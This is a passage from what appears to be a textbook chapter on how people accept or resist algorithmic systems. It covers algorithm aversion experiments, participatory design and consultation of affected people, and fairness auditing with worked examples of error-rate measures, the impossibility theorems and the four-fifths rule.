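*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined how people's beliefs change when they see a system make mistakes. In the first of its experiments, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted that person's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

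The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's predictions and the right answers. A third saw both their own predictions and the model's, and the last group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at one dollar for every prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

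People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This held in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, where people ranked American states by number of departing air passengers and made errors almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when 354 participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. When the analysis includes only people who saw the model do better, the effect remains statistically significant in three of the four experiments where this could be tested.

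The effect is not always large. Dietvorst and colleagues' biggest experiment included participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Among these participants, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

People seem to judge a model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was above 3 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its results and about 2.5 among those who had. People's confidence in their own predictions did not fall significantly after they saw their own, larger errors. Participants without any practice also expected far too much of the model. They thought it would place 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right position, but it placed six. Vendors who promise near-perfect results therefore probably make the later disappointment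 worse.

The participants were students and online workers betting a few dollars, and they had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. Most real systems let a user disagree about a single case. Three further experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting users make small corrections may therefore increase use, although some corrections will make a good forecast worse.

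By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The earlier data suggest that aversion to algorithms develops with experience, and may be stronger in people whose own judgement the system would replace. In the first business-school experiment, people who had not seen the model's mistakes were more confident in it than in themselves. Participants were also readier to bet on the model against a stranger than against their own judgement, though that comparison is between separate experiments. A test of acceptance on launch day is therefore likely to be too optimistic, and should be repeated after users have seen some errors.

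### Objections of principle

Evidence that a system works well may not matter to someone who objects to its purpose. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam, for example, opposed the city's use of an algorithm to select their applications for investigation. A person can fully understand a system and still think the state should not use it on them. Developers are tempted to treat such objections as misunderstandings that better communication would clear up, but only some are. When people object to the purpose itself, the right response may be to change it or drop the project, and consulting affected people is partly a way to find this out early.

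Many objections are conditional. Retinal Physician reports that surveys of patients and practitioners, in England and in poorer settings, found support for AI in eye screening as long as humans still oversee it and someone communicates the results clearly. That support does not extend to a later version that runs without human oversight.

Who gets asked also affects which objections come up. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare*, interviewed 38 people in the German city of Tübingen, including clinicians, students, lecturers, administrators and AI experts. All five groups raised bias and dependence on technology. The six AI experts were the only group in which nobody mentioned the effect on medical decisions or on communication between doctors and patients. Six people are too few to generalise from, but a development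 team that consults only its own members could easily miss the same concerns. The study did not interview patients, so it could not record their objections.

### What doctors say in surveys

Doctors are the most surveyed users of AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of physicians and trainees, with participants from more than 62 countries. Respondents were described as "cautiously optimistic" in 60 of the surveys (52%). As in Thailand, the reported obstacles were too many clicks and pop-up alerts, poor links to the patient-record system and no technical support when something breaks. In one survey, only 36% of physicians considered AI easy to implement.

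Such findings are useful for drawing up a list of things to check, but they are poor evidence of whether doctors will use a particular product. All 115 studies questioned people at a single point in time and recruited those who were easy to reach, for example through a professional society's mailing list, so people with strong views were probably more likely to answer. In 101 of the studies (88%), the questions were about AI in general. A doctor may like the idea of AI but detest an AI alarm on the ward, or distrust AI but use a good scan reader every day without thinking of it as AI.

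People are also unreliable judges of their own future behaviour. In 18 of the surveys, majorities of 64% to 86% said that physicians who disagreed with an AI recommendation would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. In the experiment described above, people who screened résumés with a biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. These findings don't contradict each other, because résumé screeners are not doctors, but only the experiment measured actual behaviour.

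### Measuring acceptance by behaviour

When advice comes as a number, researchers can measure how far it moves people. The participant first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice, which Logg and colleagues used in their experiments, is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 40%, the model estimates 60%, and the doctor then settles on 45%. The weight of advice is $(45-40)/(60-40) = 0.25$, so the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the doctor's first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. A mean of 0.5 could come from doctors who all move halfway, or from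 a group in which half ignore the model and half copy it.

The weight of advice also cannot show whether people changed their estimates by the right amount. The doctor should have moved further if the patient's true risk was 60%, but if it was 42%, the advice increased the doctor's error from two points to three.

Many systems give yes-or-no advice, and organisations then tend to report how often staff follow it. A high follow rate proves little. Take a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and staff who follow 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. They follow $0.9 \times 80 = 72$ right recommendations and $0.6 \times 20 = 12$ wrong ones, which makes 84% overall. Other teams could reach the same 84% in very different ways:

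| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Overall follow rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| Team B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 70% |
| Team C | 95% | 40% | 84% | 88% |

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision, and rejecting right advice leads to the wrong one. Team A, the team in the example, is correct in 80 cases out of 100, exactly as many as if it had followed the system every time, so its members' judgement adds nothing. Team B overrides the system at random and does worse than the system alone. Team C does better than the system because it tends to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. An organisation should want a team to follow right advice much more often than wrong advice. The gap between those two rates is 30 percentage points for Team A, zero for Team B and 55 for Team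 C.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without properly checking the case. It can lead a caseworker to investigate someone whose documents are in order because the model flagged the file, or to overlook an obvious error because the model did not flag it. A follow rate that covers only flagged files will miss the second mistake, so testers need to include unflagged files too.

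To calculate the two rates, testers need cases with known answers, including some in which the advice is wrong. Past or simulated cases are safest because no one's benefits or treatment depend on the result. Testers should also record how long each decision takes and why people override the advice. If overrides cluster at the busiest hours, the cause is probably practical, while a lasting drop in how often people follow the advice after one conspicuous error suggests algorithm aversion. Testers who supply the advice ready-made won't learn whether people can get good advice from the system themselves, which was a problem in a randomised trial of medical chatbots described in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

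The rates are also worth calculating separately for different groups of affected people. Suppose a welfare model wrongly flags 100 applicants in each of two groups, and caseworkers dismiss 60 of those flags in one group but only 30 in the other. The model wrongly flagged the same number of people in both groups, but 40 people in the first and 70 in the second face an unwarranted investigation.

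## Asking affected people what is fair and whether to build

Testers can learn about users by watching them work, but they have to ask affected people for their views. Those people may know of harms the developers have overlooked, have their own idea of what would be fair, or want the project dropped. How an organisation responds depends mostly on how much power it has given them.

### How much say people get

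The welfare office from the earlier examples could involve applicants at four levels:

| Level | What the office does | What happens if participants object |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Announces the model and explains how it works | The project continues |
| Consulting | Asks for views, then decides alone | Managers may change the plan or ignore the objection |
| Deciding jointly | Gives applicants' representatives a vote on set questions, such as the threshold | Both sides have to find an option they can accept |
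| Veto | Lets the representatives stop the project | The project ends |

Ranking participation by how much power it gives people goes back to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which she published after watching American cities consult residents about urban renewal. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adapts the ladder to AI and places user surveys and one-off consultations in its "tokenistic middle", where people can comment but not decide.

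Most research projects seem to give participants little say over an AI system's model or purpose. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. All 80 projects asked participants about the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for example its features or thresholds, and only eight set out to let them shape the system's purpose. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so just once. No project let participants rule out AI, but if participants had stopped a project at the start, it probably would not have led to a paper on AI design.

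*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects, with quite different results from those of Delgado and colleagues. It classed 39 as community-led, 26 as joint design and 22 as participatory governance, but only six as public consultations and six as audits. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and helped develop the model in nine. The results differ partly because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. He also searched mainly in English and German, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe.

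Neither collection includes much about ordinary companies. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems, most of them recruited through an online research panel. Of the 130, 32% said their system affected people who do not use it, but only 11% had involved any such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. None of the ten practitioners they interviewed had worked out a system's objectives with users or affected people.

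### Running the exercise

The office should first write down which decisions participants can make. It might let them choose what the notification letter explains, give them half the votes on the threshold, and allow them to recommend, but not order, that the project stop. A written record lets people judge whether taking part is worth their time and makes it harder for managers to reinterpret the exercise later. One practitioner told Kallina and colleagues about pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

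Participants can decide less when they are consulted late. The most common methods in that survey, testing prototypes (42%) and testing ease of use (41%), usually happen after someone has fixed the system's purpose. For applicants to have a say in whether to build a model, the office has to meet them before it signs a contract with a supplier.

To identify who is affected, the office can follow one application from start to finish and list everyone who would lose something if the model made a mistake. The list will include the applicant and any partner or children who live on the same payment. It should also include people who would stop applying for fear of an investigation, even though the office has no record of them.

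Affected people can be hard to recruit. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed recruitment in 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited future users of the system, or people who produced or labelled its data. Some deliberately left out people who were harder to involve, such as the patients in a project on a tool for health workers. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that their team had started with "the people we could easily contact", and so had missed those it most wanted to help.

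Kim and colleagues collected methods from several fields, including working through community groups, paying participants and fitting meetings around their lives. A welfare office could ask an independent advice centre to find people who have been through an investigation. The office must also make sure the fee does not count as income and reduce someone's benefits. Choosing names at random would avoid favouritism, but a random panel of 18 has a 40% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of applicants ($0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$). The office should therefore reserve places for small groups it has reason to worry about.

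The organisers then need to explain the system to participants using numbers of people. "Of every 150 people the model flags, 90 have done nothing wrong" is easier to discuss than a false discovery rate of 60%. The organisers should also describe what happens to a flagged person and ask participants to explain it back in their own words.

Next, the organisers should ask open questions about harm, such as "How would a mistaken investigation harm you?" and "What information should the office never use?" They should do this before showing anyone a list of fairness measures, because a list tends to narrow the answers. They then help people turn their concerns into something measurable, such as a maximum gap between the false positive rates of two groups.

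Finally, the office has to record what changed. According to Mushkani, a usable record shows when people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" for this purpose, and stresses evidence about whose values the developers used and how they combined those values. A table of each objection with the welfare office's response and reasons would be a good start, provided that participants can correct it.

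### When people write their own criteria

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tested how far people without AI training can turn their concerns into measures. They recruited 18 people through a university's public postings and social media, and spent about 95 minutes with each. The model classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, using a standard dataset of 1,000 German records with 20 features each.

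Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then saw cards explaining eight standard fairness measures, such as equal approval rates for two groups. They used a prototype tool, with a researcher's help, to turn their ideas into exact rules, decide how large a gap they would tolerate, and see whether the model passed. If the tool did not support a rule, a researcher programmed it on the spot.

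The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard measure unchanged, eight combined several, and six used a new formula for outcomes. The other 18 concerned the process, meaning which features the model may use and how much each may count. Participants also wanted to protect groups that are not on the usual legal lists, including two that an auditor with a standard checklist would have missed. One criterion required that creditworthy unskilled workers get a good rating as often as other creditworthy people. Another participant wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, while experts testing credit models usually protect only the young.

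Some of the criteria were flawed, however. Ten required developers to leave features such as gender or foreign-worker status out of the model, which may not remove the bias, as the American health-care algorithm showed. A facilitator should explain this and show participants the outcomes for each group. Some participants questioned why a bank should collect gender at all, while others wanted the bank to prove that men and women have equal chances, which it cannot do without gender data. Keeping gender in the audit records but out of the model would largely satisfy both groups.

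The results are better evidence that ordinary people can design criteria than that victims of bias have special knowledge. Only five participants reasoned from their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who had been refused before. Thirteen tried to imagine other people's positions, and at least 12 had been approved for a loan themselves.

### Auditing by non-experts

In a participatory audit, people examine a working system against standards they set themselves. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, ran these audits in three two-and-a-half-hour workshops with 21 people in total. Participants searched Wikipedia with two ranking systems, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to judge meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword system scored 0.09 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while the neural system scored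 1, the maximum.

Participants also preferred the neural system, but they noticed that the doctors were mostly men and largely European. The quality score measures only relevance, so it could not have revealed this. A count of men and women would have revealed the gender imbalance, if someone had thought to make one. The participants did have a hint, because the organisers had earlier shown them a search for "chemist" with the same lack of diversity. Their requests to know where the articles came from and to have a way to report harmful results were probably more their own ideas. When the organisers offered filters and automatic balancing, one participant compared this to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

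For the last task, the organisers tampered with the results for the query "Tylenol". They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated person's biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the ranking until facilitators repeatedly asked them to look at individual results. Rezk and colleagues think participants had come to trust the system because it had worked well earlier. That is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the tampering may simply have been hard to spot. Other auditors could also plant a known fault, because if participants miss it, their lack of complaints about the rest of the system is only weak evidence that it works well.

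Participants can find a fault without having the power to get it fixed. *WeAudit* (2025), which describes a tool for members of the public who audit generative AI, warns of a power imbalance between these auditors and the practitioners who receive their reports.

### Seventy people and a fairness dashboard

Tools that let the public choose between fairness measures usually rely on the assumption that people understand the measures once they have read an explanation. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this assumption with FairAware, a dashboard they designed with human-resources specialists. It showed the results of an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented the 10,000 job seekers and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they could check participants' answers.

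The dashboard gave each group a score on four measures. One compared the group's rate of suggestions with the average, and another estimated how many suggestions would change if a trait such as gender were switched. An overall score combined the four, and users could change how much each measure counted.

The researchers recruited 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers online. After a tutorial, the participants took a nine-question test of their understanding, six of which required written answers. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks, which were to name the group that fared worst on a trait of their choice, set the weights to match their own priorities, and look for other traits that might explain the bias. Afterwards they repeated the test and rated their own understanding.

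The median test score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%. How well people felt they understood the dashboard correlated only weakly with their scores (0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both put people in exactly the same order). It correlated more strongly with previous familiarity with fairness measures (0.51), but familiarity had no clear relationship with the test score. The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers. People who seem comfortable with fairness measures may therefore still misunderstand them.

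Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the worst-off group. Fourteen were wrong, and another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Counting the unclear answers as right would raise the success rate from 60% to 80%. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success, although those who succeeded also tended to be younger. Test score, felt understanding and mental effort did not predict it. The researchers did not assign anyone to work longer, so careful people may have both taken more time and done better, and making others spend longer might not help them.

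Users can find the worst-off group without understanding the measures, because the dashboard shows the scores side by side and they only have to pick the worst. Deciding which measure should count most is harder. Even specialists can misread the measures. The dashboard's impact ratio is one group's rate of suggestions divided by that of the most favoured group, so a low value suggests unfairness, but Verheyden and colleagues describe a high value as unfair at one point in their discussion.

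These findings come from one online session with invented data, in which participants had nothing at stake. People might try harder if their own job prospects depended on the result, or understand more after a second session.

### Do these weaknesses disqualify people?

Verheyden and colleagues respond to such results by proposing short comprehension checks inside the tool, though sceptics can use the same results to argue that fairness should be left to experts. A pop-up might ask whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse, and explain the answer to anyone who gets it wrong. This would take little effort and seems worth doing. They also suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the measures, which is riskier. In their own study, the test scores did not predict who would find the worst-off group, so weighting answers by test score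 would have discounted many correct ones. It could also discount the opinions of people who have been wrongly investigated and can describe how it harmed them, but don't know what a false positive rate is.

Better support may also raise comprehension. Participants in the credit study averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz after an hour and a half with a researcher beside them. Their quiz was multiple choice, which makes guessing easier, so the scores are not directly comparable. This kind of help takes a lot of researchers' time, as the 18 sessions produced about 30 hours of recordings.

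Another complaint is that panels are too small and unrepresentative. The credit and search studies, for example, both recruited participants around a university. How much this matters depends on the panel's purpose. If one applicant in ten has had a certain problem, a random panel of 18 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them, and one person is enough to reveal the problem. But if the office wants to know what share of applicants oppose the model, a panel that size gives a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The office should use a panel to find harms and a large random survey to measure opinion.

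Participants will also disagree, as they did about recording gender. A simple vote could let a majority that the model rarely flags overrule a minority that it flags often, so the organisers should report each group's views separately. Leaving the choice to experts would not remove the disagreement, because experts have proposed more than fifty fairness measures, many of which conflict, and choosing between them is a value judgement.

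These disputes involve two separate reasons for asking people, which Delgado and colleagues call instrumental and normative. The instrumental reason is that participation leads to a better system. Poor comprehension weakens this reason, at least for technical choices. The normative reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Poor comprehension does not remove that right, just as democracies do not require voters to understand statistics. But a right to a say is weaker than a right to decide, because taxpayers and applicants who would be paid sooner also have interests in the welfare model.

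### Consultation that cannot change the outcome

The most serious criticism is that organisers may leave out the people affected or fail to address their objections. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American systems to see what became of people's objections. One of these systems, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls a hotline. The county called community engagement "a priority" and listed six meetings about the project, but the outside participants named in its records were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations, a family court judge and others in similar roles. None of the documents lists the families whose data the model uses as participants. Other researchers who spoke to affected families recorded the objection that the model treats poverty as a sign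 of danger, but no official document mentions the county considering it.

Detroit police signed a contract for face recognition in 2017 without public input, and residents got to speak only afterwards. When the city council debated an extension in 2020, the campaigner Tawana Petty testified that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents. A councillor answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. A law passed the next year requires a hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police themselves define.

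Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem the "legibility trap". Officials decide in advance what they will record, such as the number of meetings and people's concerns about data security. A demand not to build the system fits none of these categories, so officials leave it out or record it as one preference among many. An organisation can avoid the crudest version of the trap by giving such demands their own heading in the record and answering each in writing.

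Oakland, California, went further by requiring its council to consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before approving surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena attribute this system's greater force to four conditions: a legal power to refuse that exists before consultation starts, a reviewing body independent of the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. The commission only advises, and the elected council holds the veto. The arrangement also depends on cooperation. A 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

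Three cases, chosen for their contrasts, can show that consultation sometimes changes nothing, but not how often this happens. Official documents may also leave out conversations that influenced a decision. Still, the pattern also appears outside America. Amsterdam went ahead with its welfare pilot over the objections of its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that affected communities should hold a veto directly, especially over surveillance and military AI, because advisers cannot stop a project. When a community is divided, however, it is unclear who may speak for it. A veto also leaves the current practice in place, which may be worse than the proposed system. If caseworkers pick files by hunch, and their hunches are more biased than the model, blocking the model leaves people exposed to more bias. Participants with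 a veto therefore need to see the error rates of both the current practice and the proposed system.

Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest the milder change of adding a "power test" to existing audits. Auditors would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest the results. For example, a public body should be able to switch the system off without losing essential data, and a person with a complaint should be able to reach an official who can correct the decision. The test would have exposed the absence of families in Allegheny. By comparison, European rules on assessing a system's effects on rights encourage participation only "where appropriate".

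However, asking who holds power does not change who holds it. An agency could truthfully answer that its managers set the goal and that nobody outside can contest it, and then proceed anyway. The test would constrain the agency more if certain answers prevented it from buying the system. An office that has already decided to build can still ask people how to limit the damage, but it should tell them that the decision has been made.

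## Auditing a model for fairness

Affected people can say what would be unfair, but someone still has to test whether the model does it. A fairness audit checks systematically whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups, and whether the difference is acceptable. Finding differences is mostly counting, but deciding whether they are acceptable is a value judgement. The organisation should settle that judgement before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a measure that the model happens to pass.

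### The decision, the harm and the groups

An auditor first writes down which decision the model influences and how a mistake hurts someone. Suppose the welfare office from the earlier examples investigates every application its model flags and withholds payment until the investigation ends. The main harm is then investigating someone whose application was in order. In cancer screening, the main harm would be a missed tumour, which an audit that counted only false alarms would overlook.

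The auditor then chooses the groups to compare. Some come from discrimination law, and affected people may add others, as participants in the credit study did with unskilled workers. Combinations of traits matter too. In the British test of police face-recognition software, the average for Black people hid a large difference between women and men.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 2,000 applications would leave an average of 50 in each. If the auditor runs 40 tests and treats any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time as evidence of bias, even a fair model will fail about two of them. It is better to name a few important combinations in advance and apply a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

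### The outcome data

To compare how often the model flags each group, the auditor needs only the model's outputs and each person's group. To compare errors, the auditor also needs to know which applications really contained one. Here is an invented result for two groups of 1,000 applicants, in which the office has fully checked every file:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a serious error | 100 | 200 |
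| Flagged (true positives, TP) | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 40 |
| Applications in order | 900 | 800 |
| Flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 80 |
| Not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 720 |

The base rate of faulty applications is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

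A real office would rarely check all 2,000 files, so it would have to check a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many errors the model missed. The sample has to be large because few unflagged files contain errors. In group A, only 20 of the 830 unflagged files do, so a random sample of 200 would include only about five of them.

### Five measures and the harm each one tracks

With $N$ for the number of people in a group, the usual measures are:

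$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{TP+FP}{N} \qquad \text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false positive share} = \frac{FP}{N} \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP}$$

"Selection" here means being flagged, though in hiring it would mean getting through to the next round. For the two groups of applicants, the results are:

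| Measure | Harm it tracks | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Being investigated at all, rightly or wrongly | 17% | 24% |
| Impact ratio | Unequal chances of selection | 0.71 | 1 |
| False positive rate | An honest applicant's risk of being investigated | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | Wrongful investigations, spread over the whole group | 9% | 8% |
| False discovery rate | A flagged person's chance of having done nothing wrong | 53% | 33% |

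The office could use this table to argue, truthfully, that the model is harsher on group B (by selection rate), harsher on group A (by false discovery rate) or equally harsh on both (by false positive rate).

The false positive rate fits the harm the office wrote down, because it measures the risk that someone who filled in the form correctly will be flagged. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose for its welfare model, suits a concern about how many wrongful investigations a community faces. The false discovery rate matters most once someone has been flagged. A caseworker who treats every flag as proof of guilt will be wrong about more than half of the flagged people in group A, but only a third of those in group B. Where the main harm is being overlooked, as in cancer screening, the auditor should compare the false negative rate, $FN/(FN+TP)$, which is 20% in both groups here.

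### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient to demand equality on all of these measures, but when base rates differ this is mathematically impossible for almost any useful model. The proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flags that are right, so that the false discovery rate is $1-\text{PPV}$. A group of $N$ people then has $Np(1-\text{FNR})$ right flags and $N(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ wrong ones. There are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong flags for every right one, so

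$$N(1-p)\,\text{FPR} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times Np\,(1-\text{FNR})$$

Dividing both sides by $N(1-p)$ gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For group A this is $\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{90}{80} \times 0.8 = 0.1$, and for group B it is $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{80}{160} \times 0.8 = 0.1$, which matches the table.

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates cannot be equal. Suppose the office requires the same share of wrong flags in each group, one in three, and the model catches 80% of errors in both. The model would then have to flag 10% of correct applications in group B but only 4.4% in group A. An honest applicant in group B would be more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. The conflict disappears only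 if the base rates are equal, the model never flags a correct application, or it catches no errors.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with a high-risk score were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so a score with equal PPV had to have unequal error rates.

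Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call a score calibrated if people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whatever their group. They proved that a calibrated score cannot also have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues independently found the same conflict as Chouldechova.

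The theorems show that the office has to choose, but not which option it should choose. Chouldechova offers some help by calculating how much the errors harm people. If everyone flagged receives the same penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by the size of the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. Suppose an investigation delays payment by 30 days. With the original model, honest applicants in both groups wait three extra days on average. With equal PPV, they would wait 1.3 extra days in group A and three in group B.

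Part of the conflict may also come from biased records, if officials have checked one group more often than the other.

### The four-fifths rule

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which were still in the federal code in June 2026, set a threshold for the impact ratio for American employers. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate disadvantage to a race, sex or ethnic group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

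This hiring rule works badly for fraud detection. In the example, the ratio of flag rates is $17/24 = 0.71$, which fails. With this calculation, the wrong group also appears disadvantaged, because the "underselected" group A gets fewer investigations. If the office instead counts passing without an investigation as selection, the rates for the same model and applicants are 83% and 76%, and the ratio is $76/83 = 0.92$, which meets the rule.

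Counting passes as selections fits the rule's purpose better, since selection in hiring is something people want. But it makes the rule very lenient when flags are uncommon. With group A's flag rate at 17%, the office could flag 33% of group B, almost twice the rate, and still have a ratio of 0.81. A vendor who reports only an impact ratio should therefore say what counts as selection.

The ratio also ignores the number of people. If a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily produce that difference. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is also statistically significant. For selection rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, and an overall rate $\hat{p}$, the test is

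$$z = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The value is 0.9 for the small firm and 3.9 for the welfare office, so the welfare office's difference between 17% and 24% is almost certainly not due to chance in who applied that month. Under the federal rule, such a difference can count as adverse impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths, if it is both statistically and practically significant.

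### Small groups

Every rate in an audit is an estimate, and estimates for small groups can be very rough. A common way to show this is the Wilson interval. For an observed error rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ cases, and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the model makes 10 errors in 100 cases, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With 100 errors in 1,000 cases, it runs from 8.3% to 12.0%. So if the office has only 100 correct applications from women over 60 in group B and the model flags 10 of them, these women's true risk of being wrongly flagged could be about half the average or well above it.

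An auditor can calculate the necessary sample size beforehand. The office needs about 200 correct applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 10% and 20%, and about 690 from each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15%.

In a small group, a test may find no significant difference only because there is too little data, yet this result is often taken as a pass. Stating the largest gap consistent with the data is more informative. In the example, the two false positive rates are identical, and the 95% interval for the gap extends about 2.9 percentage points either way. With 100 correct applications in each group, identical rates would be consistent with a gap of up to about eight points.

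Ferrara argues that fixed cut-offs such as the four-fifths rule raise false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones. He proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and marks a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to detect unfairness. Labelling such groups "not known" instead of listing them as passes would make an audit report more honest than most.

Studies of medical AI rarely report how well a product works for different demographic groups. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 (14% of all the studies) also reported performance for those groups. Only eight reported performance by race or ethnicity. The researchers found no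 clear sign that newer studies were better, or that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were worse. The review covers only publications found by November 2024, and one person did the searching and data extraction, but a few errors would not change the main result. A separate review of radiology software approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, found no product with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

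An overall figure says surprisingly little about a group. If a product has an overall sensitivity $S$ and a group supplies a share $x$ of the patients with the disease, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

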